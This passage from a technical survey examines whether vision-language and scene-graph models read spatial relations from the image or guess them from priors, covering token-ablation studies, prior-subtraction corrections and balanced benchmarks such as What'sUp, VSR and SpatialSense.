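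| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |

The random tokens show that the damage depends on where the tokens are. But when Neo and colleagues replaced only the object's tokens, the model still answered 85% of the yes/no questions correctly. The neighbouring tokens evidently hold much of the information too. In the encoder, every patch exchanges information with all the others, so a token from the grass beside a horse may contain some information about the horse.

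Lan and colleagues give the same warning about a test in which they deleted image tokens at random. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE with three-quarters of the tokens gone. They also found that tokens from different parts of an image become more alike in the later layers of the encoder, which is consistent with those layers mixing information.

Neo and colleagues kept only images in which LLaVA failed to identify the object once noise covered it, so the surroundings alone were never enough to identify it. The drops they measured are therefore larger than they would be for a random set of photographs. Filtering the images this way makes sense for locating the information, but it prevents a direct comparison with the drops in Lan and colleagues' test.

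### When the relation survives the loss of an object

*Grounding Isn't Knowing*, published in August 2026, describes the same kind of token replacement in a test of spatial relations. The researchers used 614 photographs from What'sUp, a test set in which objects appear equally often in each position. In each photograph, a target object is left of, right of, in front of or behind a reference object.

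The models had two tasks, drawing a box around each object and choosing the relation from four options. The researchers scored each box at three levels of strictness and averaged the results. They replaced the tokens of one object at a time, using a mask that matched the object or was one token narrower or wider on every side. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Tokens replaced | Share of all tokens | Locating the target | Locating the reference | Naming the relation |
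|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target, narrower mask | 2.2% | 84.6% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Target | 4.2% | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target, wider mask | 6.7% | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Reference | 6.5% | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Reference, wider mask | 10.2% | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |
| Random | 6.7% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 94.5% |

Without the target's tokens, the model seldom drew an accurate box around the target, but it named the relation correctly in only 8 fewer of the 614 photographs. The researchers conclude that the model needs the objects' approximate locations but not their exact boundaries.

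They also write that accurate boxes depend on the inside of the object, which doesn't fit Qwen2.5-VL's results. The narrower mask removed more than half of the target's tokens, all from the inside, but the boxes stayed as accurate as before. The model seems to have drawn its boxes from the tokens along the edge.

#### Why this isn't a guess from the object names

An object-pair prior can't explain the model's 94.8% accuracy with one of the objects removed, because the object names in this test don't make one position more likely than another. The researchers left out the photographs with "on" and "under" but kept four answer options, so a model that always answered "left" would get about a third right, and a model given only the object names could do little better.

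The model must therefore still have been getting the answer from the image. There are at least three places where it could have found it:

- The neighbouring tokens may have held information about the target, as they did for Neo and colleagues.
- The gap may have marked the target's position. A patch of identical average tokens looks unlike the rest of the image, and a model that can see the reference object and the gap can work out which is on the left.
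- The reference object's place in the frame may have been a clue. A photographer who puts a mug to the left of a chair may leave room for it, so that the chair ends up on the right.

The wider mask lowered relation accuracy to 89.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that the surroundings matter, but the extra masked tokens may also have contained remaining information about the target. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The gap remained even with the wider mask.

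#### Why a steady score of 25% shows nothing

LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.8% on relations with the full image and between 24.4% and 24.9% in every other condition. Chance is 25%, so the model did no better than guessing even with the full image, and its steady score can't be used to tell whether relations depend on the objects' tokens.

The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA started at 40.2%, which is 15 points above chance. The wider mask on the reference object lowered its score by 3.9 points, about a quarter of that margin. Qwen2.5-VL started 71 points above chance and lost 3.3 points with the same mask, less than a twentieth of its margin.

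### Where the relation forms inside the model

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* also examined the layers at which position information and the answer appear. It trained probes to read each visual token's position in the image from the language model's internal vectors. In Qwen2.5-VL, the position was easiest to read around layer 10. For the answer, it passed each layer's vectors through the model's final output step, a method known as the logit lens. Qwen2.5-VL's answers stayed near chance in the early layers and improved sharply only after layer 19.

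In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probes could also recover the positions, but the model's answers were never above chance. A model can therefore encode token positions without using them to work out a relation.

#### Blocking access to the objects

In another test, the researchers left the tokens unchanged but blocked the question and answer from using the objects' tokens. When they did this in every layer, the larger LLaVA's relation accuracy fell towards chance. Qwen2.5-VL also got worse, by more than when they blocked random tokens.

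This seems to conflict with the mild effect of replacing the tokens. One possible reason is that replacement leaves a visible gap at the object's position, whereas blocking hides that position from the question. Or blocking may have covered both objects at once, while replacement removed only one. Testing both methods on one object and then on both would show which explanation is right.

#### Separate attention heads

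The last set of tests concerns attention heads, the small parts of each layer that move information between tokens. The researchers made pairs of images, one with the target and one in which a program had painted it out. They ran the model on the second image but copied in the output of one head from the first. They then calculated how much of the lost performance this restored:

mediation fraction = (L₂ − L₂ with the copied head) ÷ (L₂ − L₁)

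L is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. L₁ is its value when the target is in the image, and L₂ is its value when the target is painted out. A fraction of 1 means one head restores all the log-probability the model lost, and 0 means it restores none.

In Qwen2.5-VL, the 10 most important heads for locating objects and the 10 most important for relations had 2 heads in common. Two random sets of 10 from the model's 784 heads would share about 0.1 on average. The top 50 of each had 3 in common, about as many as two random sets of 50 would share. The two tasks thus seem to share a few of their most important heads, but beyond those the overlap is no greater than chance.

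The tasks are not independent, even though they use separate heads. When the researchers switched off the heads that mattered most for locating objects, relation accuracy also dropped strongly. The head results for LLaVA-1.5-7B deserve less weight because that model could not do the four-way relation task. They come from a simpler yes/no version, and only from pairs in which the model answered correctly before the object was removed.

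### Blanking the image when the model still has the boxes

Neau's relation model, RelateAnything, receives the objects' bounding boxes as a separate input, so it still has their exact positions when their pixels are removed. Yet replacing the image with a blank one changed nearly all of the model's spatial answers, which fits poorly with Neau's view that it gets positions from the boxes alone.

Neau's other results also suggest that the pixels matter more than this. When Neau gave the model the visual features of a different photograph, its accuracy on PSG fell from 43% to about 14%. Removing the box coordinates lowered it only to about 33%. These figures cover all relations, so they don't show what the model's accuracy on spatial relations alone depends on. In another test, changing the objects' appearance altered the predicted relation far more often than a control change did.

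The low survival rate may reflect the model's default answers. If the model answers "wearing" for most pairs when shown a blank image, its earlier "wearing" answers will seem to survive and its "above" answers will not, whatever information it used to produce them. A tester can check this by listing the model's answers to blank images.

Neau also removed everything outside the smallest box around both objects. Between 75% and 92% of the model's first choices stayed the same, and Neau concludes that the wider scene rarely changes the answer. That conclusion fits the upper figure, but at the lower one, removing the scene changed a quarter of the answers. The remaining pixels still include both objects and everything between them, so the test doesn't show whether the model reads the relation or guesses it from the objects.

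Neau warns that the results of all such tests can depend on how the model was trained. A probe of whether the model's spatial predictions respond to changed evidence gave values from 0.01 to 0.81, depending only on the learning rate for the image encoder. The learning rate sets how strongly each training step changes the model. Depending on which version they trained, a researcher could have reported that the model ignores the evidence or that it responds to it. Neau accepts that this rules out any claim about grounding based on a single training run, including Neau's own.

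### Controls for removing parts of an image

1. Replace an equal number of random tokens, and repeat this with several random draws. With the wider mask on the target, Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.4 points on relations, but it also lost 1.6 points when the same number of random tokens went missing. The target and its surroundings account for the other 4.8.
2. Also replace a compact block of background tokens with the same shape as the object. Scattered tokens are a weak control, because their neighbours remain and hold similar information. Neo and colleagues replaced 250 of the 576 tokens at random without changing any of LLaVA's yes/no answers.
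3. Use several fill values, such as black, grey, noise, an average token and tokens from another photograph. If the result depends on the fill, report each value separately.
4. Use several mask sizes, from slightly inside the object to at least two tokens beyond it. A single size can't show whether the object's information has gone or has only moved to the edge.
5. Ask the model to name the object that should be missing. If it still can, the removal has failed, and a correct relation is no surprise.
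6. Remove the subject and the object separately and then together. With one object left, its pose or its place in the frame may be enough to give the relation away.
7. Give the score with the full image and the chance level beside every result, and leave out models that start at chance.
8. If the test involves training a model, repeat it with several training runs and settings.

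## Subtracting the prior from a prediction

An ablated run can also correct a model's answer. If a model still gives "on" a high score without the visual features of a dog and a surfboard, most of that score probably came from a prior. Subtracting the ablated score from the original score should leave the part that depends on what the two objects look like.

### The total direct effect

Tang and colleagues proposed this correction in 2020 for models that predict relations between detected objects. In these models, the score for each relation combines the visual features of the subject and object, their names, and the features of the image region around both. The correction needs no retraining:

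1. Run the trained model normally and record its score for every relation.
2. Replace the visual features of the subject and object with a dummy value. Tang and colleagues used the average features of the training set, which worked slightly better than zeros.
3. Run the model again, keeping the names and the surrounding region from the normal run.
4. Subtract these scores from the normal ones, and choose the relation with the largest difference.

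In causal inference, this difference is the total direct effect:

TDE = Y(x, z, u) − Y(x̄, z, u)

Y is the set of relation scores, x the visual features of the two objects, x̄ the dummy value, z the object names and u the rest of the image.

The total effect lets the names change as well. The model normally works out the names from the features, so dummy features produce dummy names, z̄:

TE = Y(x, z, u) − Y(x̄, z̄, u)

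The total effect removes only a general preference, such as the preference for "on" across the whole dataset. The total direct effect also removes the preference tied to the specific objects, such as a dog and a surfboard, so it is closer to removing the object-pair prior.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the method with a dog standing on a surfboard. The scores below are invented.

| Relation | Normal run | Features replaced | Features and names replaced | TDE | TE |
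|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| standing on | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| sitting on | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

"On" scores highest in the normal run, but it scores almost as high without the objects' features. The dog's straight legs raise the score for "standing on" by 1.8 and barely affect "sitting on", so both subtractions change the answer to "standing on". The original answer was also correct, since a dog standing on a surfboard is on it, but the new answer is more specific.

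### Gains on rare relations, losses on common ones

The table gives results for a rebuilt MotifNet that adds its three inputs together. The model received the true boxes and names from Visual Genome. Unseen triplets are those that never occur in the training set.

| Method | Recall at 100 | Mean recall at 100 | Recall at 100, unseen triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
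| Rare relations weighted up in training | 61.7 | 21.9 | 0.9 |
| Rare relations sampled more often in training | 66.7 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Score from the object features alone | 66.9 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Total effect | 51.7 | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Total direct effect | 51.4 | 29.1 | 18.2 |

The total direct effect nearly doubles mean recall, but it lowers ordinary recall by 16.5 points, to well below the frequency baseline's 62.2. Tang and colleagues found that for most of the lost answers, the correction had replaced a common relation such as "on" with a more specific one such as "standing on". If the annotator wrote "on", the more specific answer counts as wrong even when it is true. The labels can't show how often this happened.

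The gain on unseen triplets from subtracting the prior depends on how the model combines its inputs. In a version of MotifNet that multiplies them through a gate, subtraction raised recall on these triplets only from 10.6 to 11.0. When that version also had to find and name the objects, subtraction cut ordinary recall from 37.8 to 8.4 and raised mean recall only from 8.5 to 9.9.

A retrieval test gives better evidence that the corrected relations contain information from the image. Tang and colleagues turned each image into a list of objects and relations, and used human captions to search for the right list among 1,000. The correction improved the median rank of the right image from 155 to 91. A relation guessed from the object names would add little to a list that already contains those names. In one example, the uncorrected model predicted that a girl was "holding" a kite she was not touching,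 and the corrected model predicted "looking at".

### How much of the gain comes from the image

When a model adds its inputs together, the total direct effect has a simple form. Write the score as a(x) + b(u) + c(z), with one term each for the object features, the surrounding region and the names. The last two terms are the same in both runs, so

TDE = a(x) − a(x̄)

The subtraction removes the effect of the object names, as intended, but it also removes the effect of the surrounding region. That region contains the dog and the surfboard, so any evidence of standing that the model found there is lost. The object features, however, include the positions of the boxes, so a guess based on the layout can survive the subtraction.

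The "object features alone" row of the table is a(x) without a(x̄) subtracted. Its mean recall is 17.6, and the subtraction raises this to 29.1. But a(x̄) has no information about how the two objects look. In MotifNet it can vary with their names, but not with whether the dog is standing or sitting. So 11.5 of the 13.3 points gained come from a shift in the scores that doesn't depend on the objects' appearance.

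The total effect removes only the general preference. The total direct effect also removes the preference for the particular pair of names, which added just 0.1 points to mean recall. This mattered more when the model had to name the objects itself. Recall on unseen triplets was then 4.5 with the total direct effect and 2.0 with the total effect.

Wang and Liu (2024), in *Predicate Debiasing in Vision-Language Models Integration for Scene Graph Generation Enhancement*, explain why such a shift raises mean recall. Ordinary recall rewards a model for expecting relations as often as they occur in training, while mean recall rewards it for expecting them all equally often. A model trained for one can be adjusted for the other:

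adjusted score(r) = score(r) − log P_train(r) + log P_target(r)

For mean recall, the target probability is the same for every relation, so the adjustment amounts to subtracting the logarithm of each relation's training frequency from its score. If "on" makes up 30% of the labels and "carrying" 0.3%, the score for "carrying" rises by 4.6 relative to the score for "on" in every image.

With this adjustment, ViLT and Oscar, two vision-language models fine-tuned on Visual Genome, reached a mean recall at 100 of 44.5 and 41.3. Wang and Liu list 28.7 for an older model, VCTree, with the total direct effect. Because the models differ, the figures don't show which correction is better, only that a model can have very high mean recall with a fixed shift. With such a shift, more answers may depend on weak visual evidence, but the shift adds no evidence, so a rise in mean recall doesn't prove that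 a model is getting more information from the image.

### Subtraction removes useful priors too

Suppose the dog-and-surfboard model also scores "carrying", at −1.0 in the normal run and −3.5 with the features replaced. The difference is 2.5, more than the 1.8 for "standing on", so the corrected model answers that the dog is carrying the surfboard. The subtraction removed a useful prior against "carrying". Tang and colleagues report that their corrected model similarly overuses action words. It chose "holding" for the relation between a pole and a sign, where "on" would be more natural.

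A milder correction keeps part of the prior. Wan, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Region Guidance*, black out the objects in the image itself, which makes the method usable with models that generate text. They then combine the two runs:

corrected score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × score with the objects blacked out

The paper sets α to 1 throughout. If the blacked-out run measured the prior p exactly, and the visible objects added v, the result would be p + 2v, which doubles the visual evidence but leaves the prior in place. With the invented scores, the same formula gives 4.8 for "standing on", 4.2 for "on", 1.6 for "sitting on" and 1.5 for "carrying". The answer is still "standing on", and "carrying" is no longer close.

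In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model says that a bowl is under a chair when the bowl is to the chair's right. The model still favours "under" when black boxes cover both objects, and subtracting this prior changes the answer to "right". On the hardest setting of What'sUp, where the object names don't favour any position, the method improved LLaVA-1.6-34B by up to 10 points. Some of that gain could come from removing a general bias toward one preposition, so that visual information already in the scores decides the answer.

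As in other image ablations, the researcher has to choose a dummy value to replace the removed visual information. Black boxes, average features and noise each give a different estimate of the prior, and none of these estimates is the same as the object-pair prior counted from data. Wan and colleagues got better results by covering each object separately than by blacking out the whole image or only the objects' exact shapes.

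### Correcting the score of a caption

A model that scores whole captions allows a similar correction. Lin and colleagues divide a caption's probability given the image by a power of its probability without the image:

corrected score = P(t | I) ÷ P(t)^α

Here t is the caption and I is the image. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if caption frequencies differ between training and test but the distribution of images for each caption does not. If the frequencies match, the best α is 0, so the prior is not subtracted. If every caption is equally likely in the test, the best α is 1, and the score ranks captions by their pointwise mutual information with the image. Values in between suit a test whose caption frequencies are uneven, but less so than in training.

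One could estimate P(t) by averaging the caption's probability over thousands of training images, but Lin and colleagues found that one to three images of random noise worked about as well.

Their two kitchen captions can illustrate the correction with invented probabilities. Given a photograph of people posing, the model assigns 0.0020 to "people are cooking in a kitchen" and 0.0015 to "people are posing in a kitchen". Given noise, it assigns them 0.0010 and 0.0003. Without a correction, the cooking caption scores higher. With α = 1, the scores are 2 for cooking and 5 for posing, so the model chooses the posing caption. Any α above about 0.24 changes the choice.

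The table gives results for BLIP. The blind column uses P(t) alone. VL-CheckList is another benchmark of true and altered captions, and the SugarCrepe row covers replaced objects and attributes as well as relations.

| Test | Chance | Blind | α = 0 | α = 1 | α tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50% | 75.9% | 90.8% | 77.8% | 92.8% |
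| SugarCrepe, replacements | 50% | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Winoground, text score | 25% | 0% | 27.5% | 33.7% | 36.6% |

(The blind score on Winoground follows from its scoring rule.)

On ARO, BLIP scores only 1.5 points higher with the photograph than with noise. Full correction lowers the score to 68.1%, but this may understate the share that BLIP reads from the image. Dividing by a very small probability tends to inflate the scores of rare captions, and ARO's false captions are rare because they are absurd. SugarCrepe balanced its captions against two text-only scorers, yet BLIP's own prior still favors the right caption in 75.9% of its items.

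Tuning α maximizes the score on a particular benchmark, including whatever the benchmark's shortcuts contribute, so the tuned score doesn't show how much a model uses the image. On ARO, the tuned score is no better than the uncorrected one because the prior helps so much in rejecting absurd captions. For diagnosis, a tester should fix α in advance and report the results for both α = 0 and α = 1.

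The correction also helped a stronger model, LLaVA-1.5, on Winoground. With α = 1, its text score rose from 36.3% to 44.3% and its group score from 24.8% to 27.5%. Its image score stayed at 37.0%. That test compares two images for the same caption, so the correction divides both scores by the same number and cannot change which is higher.

#### When little remains after the correction

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, tried a similar correction on six CLIP-type models. They took each caption's average score over a large set of images from another source and subtracted it from the caption's score for the test image. On their What'sUp photographs, the correction changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +2.9 points. The highest corrected accuracy was 32.9%, where chance is 25%. These figures use whichever way of computing the prior worked best for each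 model.

A stricter measure counts a model as correct only if it is right on both of two photographs with opposite relations, such as a mug on a table and the same mug under it. On the half of What'sUp with tables and chairs, subtracting the prior raised one version of CLIP from 0.5% to 8.7% on this measure, where chance is 6.3%. The correction probably removed a fixed preference for certain prepositions, and what remained was close to guessing. Kamath and colleagues conclude that priors on the captions can't fully explain the poor results. The correction was useful for diagnosing these models, though it didn't improve them much.

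### Corrections learned from label counts

Many later corrections estimate the prior from labels instead of measuring it by removing something from the image. Wang and Liu wanted to correct ViLT and Oscar without fine-tuning but could not count relations in the models' original training data, so they searched for the relation frequencies that, once subtracted, made the models' answers best fit Visual Genome's labels. ViLT's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 67.1%, and from 18.8% to 20.9% on triplets missing from Visual Genome's training set. Part of this improvement comes from adapting the model to the way Visual Genome is labeled.

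In *A Causal Adjustment Module for Debiasing Scene Graph Generation*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a small network to produce a separate correction factor for each triplet, then multiply the original model's scores by these factors. The network's inputs are the frequencies, in the training data, of objects, objects that appear together, object pairs and relations. With MotifNet, mean recall at 100 rose from 16.8 to 39.3 while ordinary recall fell only from 67.9 to 63.4, a much better tradeoff than the total direct effect offers.

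However, the factors depend on names and counts, not on pixels. They may stop a bad prior from outweighing the visual evidence, or they may supply a better prior. The results on unseen triplets suggest that the better prior matters. Recall at 100 on these triplets rose from 9.4 to 13.5 with the basic method, and to 20.3 when Liu and colleagues added object pairs inferred from similar words. For example, if a girl sits on a chair in the training data, a boy may do so too. A model can therefore improve on unseen triplets by guessing better from the names.

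*CAGE-SGG* (2026) returns to changing the visual evidence. It takes the most probable relations for a pair of objects and checks each one against edits meant to break it. Masking the objects helped, edits aimed at the relation helped more, and combining changes to the image with changes to its features helped most. The method also did better on a test of common object pairs in uncommon relations, such as a person with a horse but not riding it. Results on this test are more relevant evidence than mean recall because the usual relation is the wrong answer.

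### Checking a correction against noise

A subtraction can also improve a score for reasons unrelated to the prior. The clearest evidence comes from contrastive decoding, a family of methods meant to stop models from describing objects that aren't in the image. These methods use the same formula as Wan and colleagues but usually disturb the whole input, for example by adding noise to the image. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argued that the methods' gains on the POPE benchmark were misleading.

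*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the corrections lower the score of a false "yes" more than that of a true one, as a useful correction should. Across pairs of false and true answers, the method that adds noise to the image did this 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Two other methods did so 64% and 69% of the time, but one of them raised the score of "yes" on average even when the object was absent.

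In captioning, most of the improvement came from an extra rule that discards unlikely words and so makes the model choose its most probable word more often. When Bendre and colleagues kept that rule but replaced the correction with random noise of the same size, the results were as good or better.

These experiments concern objects rather than relations. They don't refute Wan and colleagues, who covered specific objects in the image and already had their models choose the most probable word. But the same control works for any corrected relation score. A tester can replace the measured correction with random noise of the same size, and then with one fixed shift per relation. If the fixed shift raises the score as much as the measured correction does, the ablated run has contributed nothing specific to the image.

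## Test sets on which guessing cannot pay

A tester has to estimate a prior before subtracting it from a prediction, and the estimate can be wrong. The tester can instead choose test items on which the prior doesn't help. If a test has one photograph of a man riding a horse and another of the same man leading it, a model that knows only the object names gets one of the two right whatever it answers.

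To keep models from succeeding by guessing, test designers have staged photographs, paid annotators to find examples that a simple model gets wrong, tested on combinations missing from the training data, and generated artificial scenes. Each method prevents some kinds of guessing but not others.

### The same objects in every relation

What'sUp, the photograph set by Kamath and colleagues used in the subtraction and token replacement tests described earlier, contains 205 sets of four photographs. The team put a camera on a tripod and moved only the objects. In 408 of the 820 photographs, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table, chair or armchair. In the other 412, it is in front of, behind, left of or right of another object on a black tabletop. People usually photograph dogs under tables, so the team used treats to get a dog onto one. The model must choose among four captions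 that differ only in the preposition.

A rule that uses only the object names gives the same answer for all four photographs in a set. That answer is right for exactly one of them, so the rule scores 25% however strong the prior is. It scores zero on pair accuracy, which requires correct answers for both photographs in an opposite pair, and on set accuracy, which requires correct answers for all four. Random guessing gets 0.4% of the sets right.

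In 2023, the best of 18 models got 47.8% of the photographs right. Some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photograph. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), Deng, Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with newer models.

| Model | Tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2023 | 31.0% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned on visual questions | 2023 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2026 | 81.5% |
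| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2026 | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2026 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2026 | 99.5% |
| People (sample of 100) | 2023 | 100% |

The object names can't explain this rise. GPT-5 got about four of the 820 photographs wrong, so What'sUp no longer separates the best models. Less tidy photographs of real rooms still separate them. Deng and colleagues labelled such photographs with one of six relations between two objects, and GPT-5 scored 87.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B 76.0%, where chance is 16.7%.

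In What'sUp, a model can still use the layout of the image as a cue. Comparing the positions of the two objects is a fair way to tell left from right. "In front of" is less clear-cut, because an object nearer the camera usually also sits lower in the picture, so a model could answer from vertical position without judging depth. The photographs have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them.

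Priors can still affect individual answers in the half with furniture, where a mug usually belongs on the table. A model that favours the answer "on" does well on the "on" photographs and badly on the "under" ones. The prior alone can raise the model's accuracy on the "on" photographs, but not its average accuracy. Accuracy for a single preposition is therefore not reliable evidence that the model reads the relation, but pair accuracy reveals the bias.

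*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) uses the photographs in two stricter formats. In the first, the model answers two questions about each photograph, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". It has to get both right, so always saying "yes" scores zero. In the second, the model chooses among the four captions in four rotated orders, and the score is its average accuracy across those orders, so a preference for the first option doesn't raise the score.

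Researchers can also use controlled photographs to test a model's internal vectors. Kamath and colleagues took CLIP's vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the vector for the mug under the table, and added the vector for a bowl under the table. If CLIP represented "on" and "under" in the same way for every object, the result should be closest to the vector for the bowl on the table. Across four CLIP-type models, this held for only 9% of the sums, compared with 61% when the photographs differed in color instead of position. Picking one of the four bowl photographs at random would give 25%. The score is probably lower because the sum includes the vector for the bowl under the table and tends to stay close to it.

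### Captions that are true of one photograph and false of another

Staging photographs takes work and limits a test to objects that a team can move around. Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, or VSR, looked for a similar balance in existing COCO photographs:

1. Choose two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and find two photographs that each show exactly one of both.
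2. Ask an annotator to complete "The cat is … the laptop" with a relation from a fixed list, so that the sentence is true of one photograph and false of the other.
3. Show each photograph and sentence to at least three other people, without the original label, and keep the item if at least two thirds of them agree with that label.

The dataset has 10,972 items covering 66 relations. The model answers "true" or "false" to each. Two people who took a sample of 500 items averaged 95.4% accuracy.

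Each sentence initially had one photograph that made it true and one that made it false, so a model that sees only the text should score no more than 50%. The balance is imperfect because the team checked items one at a time and dropped 14% of them, which left some sentences with only one photograph.

The two photographs also differ in much more than the relation. A cat on a laptop may be shown close up at a desk, and a cat beside one in a wide view of a room, so a model may be able to guess the answer from the scene or the layout. The 2022 results suggest that positions mattered a great deal. After training on VSR, LXMERT and ViLT, which encode positions explicitly, scored 70.1% and 69.3%, while VisualBERT, which does not, scored 55.2%. All three were close to chance on relations that depend on which way an object faces, such as "facing away from".

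Object positions in the image don't determine every label, because VSR counts a sentence as true if it holds from either the camera's viewpoint or the object's. For example, a plant to the left of a bench in the image may be on the bench's own right. Of 616 true statements about left and right, 84% hold only from the camera's viewpoint, 11% only from the object's and 5% from both. A rule based on box positions would get that 11% wrong.

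*Explainable and Resource-Efficient Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs for Decision-Critical Applications* (July 2026) reports a score of 78.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with depth information added to the prompt, which is much higher than the 2022 scores but still well below human performance. Adding spatial relations as well lowered the score to 74.1%. Neither figure measures the model without added information.

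The paper also gives a precision of 86.6% and a recall of 71.6% for the better run. Together with the accuracy, these imply that about 54% of the statements were true, so always answering "true" would score 54%, and that the model correctly labeled about 87% of the false statements but only 72% of the true ones. Statements that are true only from the object's side may account for some of its errors on the true ones.

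### Asking annotators to beat a simple model

For SpatialSense, Yang and colleagues had annotators play against a program they called a robot. Each annotator received an image and a request for either a true or a false statement. The annotator clicked on two objects, named them and chose one of nine spatial relations. The robot then used the names and the clicked points to guess whether the statement was true. If it guessed right, the annotator was shown which cue had given the answer away and had to try again.

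Other workers checked the statements and drew boxes around the objects. The finished set has 17,498 statements, and half of those for each relation are true.

To measure the game's effect, the team collected a second set without the robot and compared equal-sized samples. A model given only the names scored 69.2% on this ordinary set and 56.4% on SpatialSense. A model given only the boxes scored 71.3% and 65.2%. The game removed two thirds of the names-only model's advantage over chance, but less than a third of the boxes-only model's.

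The table gives the results for the full set, and for a relabelled part of it called SpatialSense+. Chance is 50% for both.

| Input | SpatialSense | SpatialSense+ |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 60.1% | not reported |
| Boxes only | 68.8% | 77.6% |
| Names and boxes | 71.1% | 73.9% |
| Best model that uses the image | 71.3% | 80.0% |
| People | 94.6% | not reported |

Boxes alone reach 68.8% even though an item could enter the set only after the robot failed on it, probably for several reasons. The robot received only two points, while boxes also give the objects' sizes and how much they overlap. It averaged a guess from the names and a guess from the points, so a confident wrong guess from the names could outweigh a correct one from the points. It was also trained on earlier data, whereas the boxes-only model was trained on SpatialSense itself and could pick up the tricks that annotators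 used against the robot. Yang and colleagues retrained the robot from time to time to limit such tricks.

The best image model of 2019, DRNet, scored only 2.5 points higher than the boxes-only model. The team also checked whether the image models failed on the same items as the simple baselines. The errors of Vip-CNN, which uses only visual features, correlated at 0.60 with those of the boxes-only model and at 0.05 with those of the names-only model, which suggests that Vip-CNN relied on layout.

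#### Cleaner labels made the boxes more useful

In *Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations Between Objects?*, Wen, Jayaraman and Gao (2024) found that the SpatialSense labels sometimes used the viewer's left and sometimes the object's left, and that they followed idioms such as "boy in snow". They wrote strict definitions and relabelled 7,254 statements to make SpatialSense+.

The boxes-only model then averaged 77.6% across the relations and scored more than 91% on "left" and "right". Under the strict definitions, box coordinates are enough to determine whether one object is to the right of another. The confusing viewpoints had made the original set harder for the boxes-only model, and removing that confusion made the coordinates a useful cue again. A high boxes-only score therefore shows which relations can be determined from the boxes, and is not always a flaw in the test.

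Relations that depend on depth are more informative. RelatiViT, Wen and colleagues' own model, beat the box baseline by only 2.4 points overall, but by 8.8 points on "in front of" and 6.8 on "behind". GPT-4V, a general model from 2023, scored 68.3% overall, below the box baseline.

### Combinations that were not in training

A test can also use combinations that are absent from the training data. VSR has both a random split and a split by concept. In the concept split, no object type, such as "dog", appears in both the training and the test data.

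| Model | Random split | Split by concept |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| ViLT | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| VisualBERT | 55.2% | 51.0% |
| CLIP, not trained on VSR | 56.0% | 54.5% |

It would be easy to conclude that LXMERT and ViLT had relied on an object-pair prior and lost it. But VSR gives most of its sentences one true and one false photograph, so the object names could not have helped much on the random split either. Other explanations fit better:

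- The models may have been worse at recognising or locating objects on which they had not been fine-tuned.
- They may have lost knowledge about how a relation looks with particular objects. On "near", "far from" and similar relations, accuracy fell from close to 75% to chance. Liu and colleagues point out that being near an oven and being near a train involve very different distances. A model needs that knowledge to read the relation correctly, so it is not a shortcut.
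- The split by concept leaves 4,713 training items instead of 7,680. Liu and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because most models had stopped improving at about three quarters of the smaller set.
- The test items may be harder. CLIP had no VSR training to lose and fell by only 1.5 points, which suggests that they are not much harder, but CLIP was too close to chance to be a sensitive check.

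The smaller test has 616 items, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. LXMERT's and ViLT's scores fell by too much for sampling noise to explain, but the difference between the two drops could be noise.

#### Removing the combination and keeping the objects

Holding out triplets instead of objects avoids some of this ambiguity. For example, a model might see people riding horses and people walking dogs in training, but a person riding a dog only in the test. *Weakly-supervised learning of visual relations* (Peyre, Laptev and colleagues, 2017) reports results on such a test, where about 10% of the triplets were new. The table shows recall at 50 when the model is given the true object boxes.

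| Input | All triplets | Unseen triplets | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 48.4 | 12.9 | 27% |
| Boxes only | 42.2 | 22.2 | 53% |
| Appearance only | 46.3 | 16.1 | 35% |
| Boxes and appearance | 50.4 | 23.6 | 47% |
| Boxes, appearance and names | 52.6 | 21.6 | 41% |

The boxes-only model lost almost half its score on unseen triplets even though it never received the object names, so a large drop there does not by itself show that a model was guessing from the names. Unseen triplets may involve rarer relations or unusual layouts, which make them harder for any model.

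The last two rows are better evidence of a prior. Adding the names raised recall on all triplets by 2.2 points but lowered it by 2.0 points on the unseen ones, where the training statistics did not apply.

In *SCoRD*, Yang, Kafle and colleagues (2024) vary how much of the prior a model can learn. From Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs, they chose 104 combinations of relation and object, such as holding an umbrella. They removed half of the training examples for 52 combinations and all of them for the other 52. A model can still learn about umbrellas and about holding from other examples, so removing the combination doesn't make the object unfamiliar.

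Such splits work only if the tester controls the training data. If a general model is trained on billions of web images, those images almost certainly include someone holding an umbrella.

### Unusual relations

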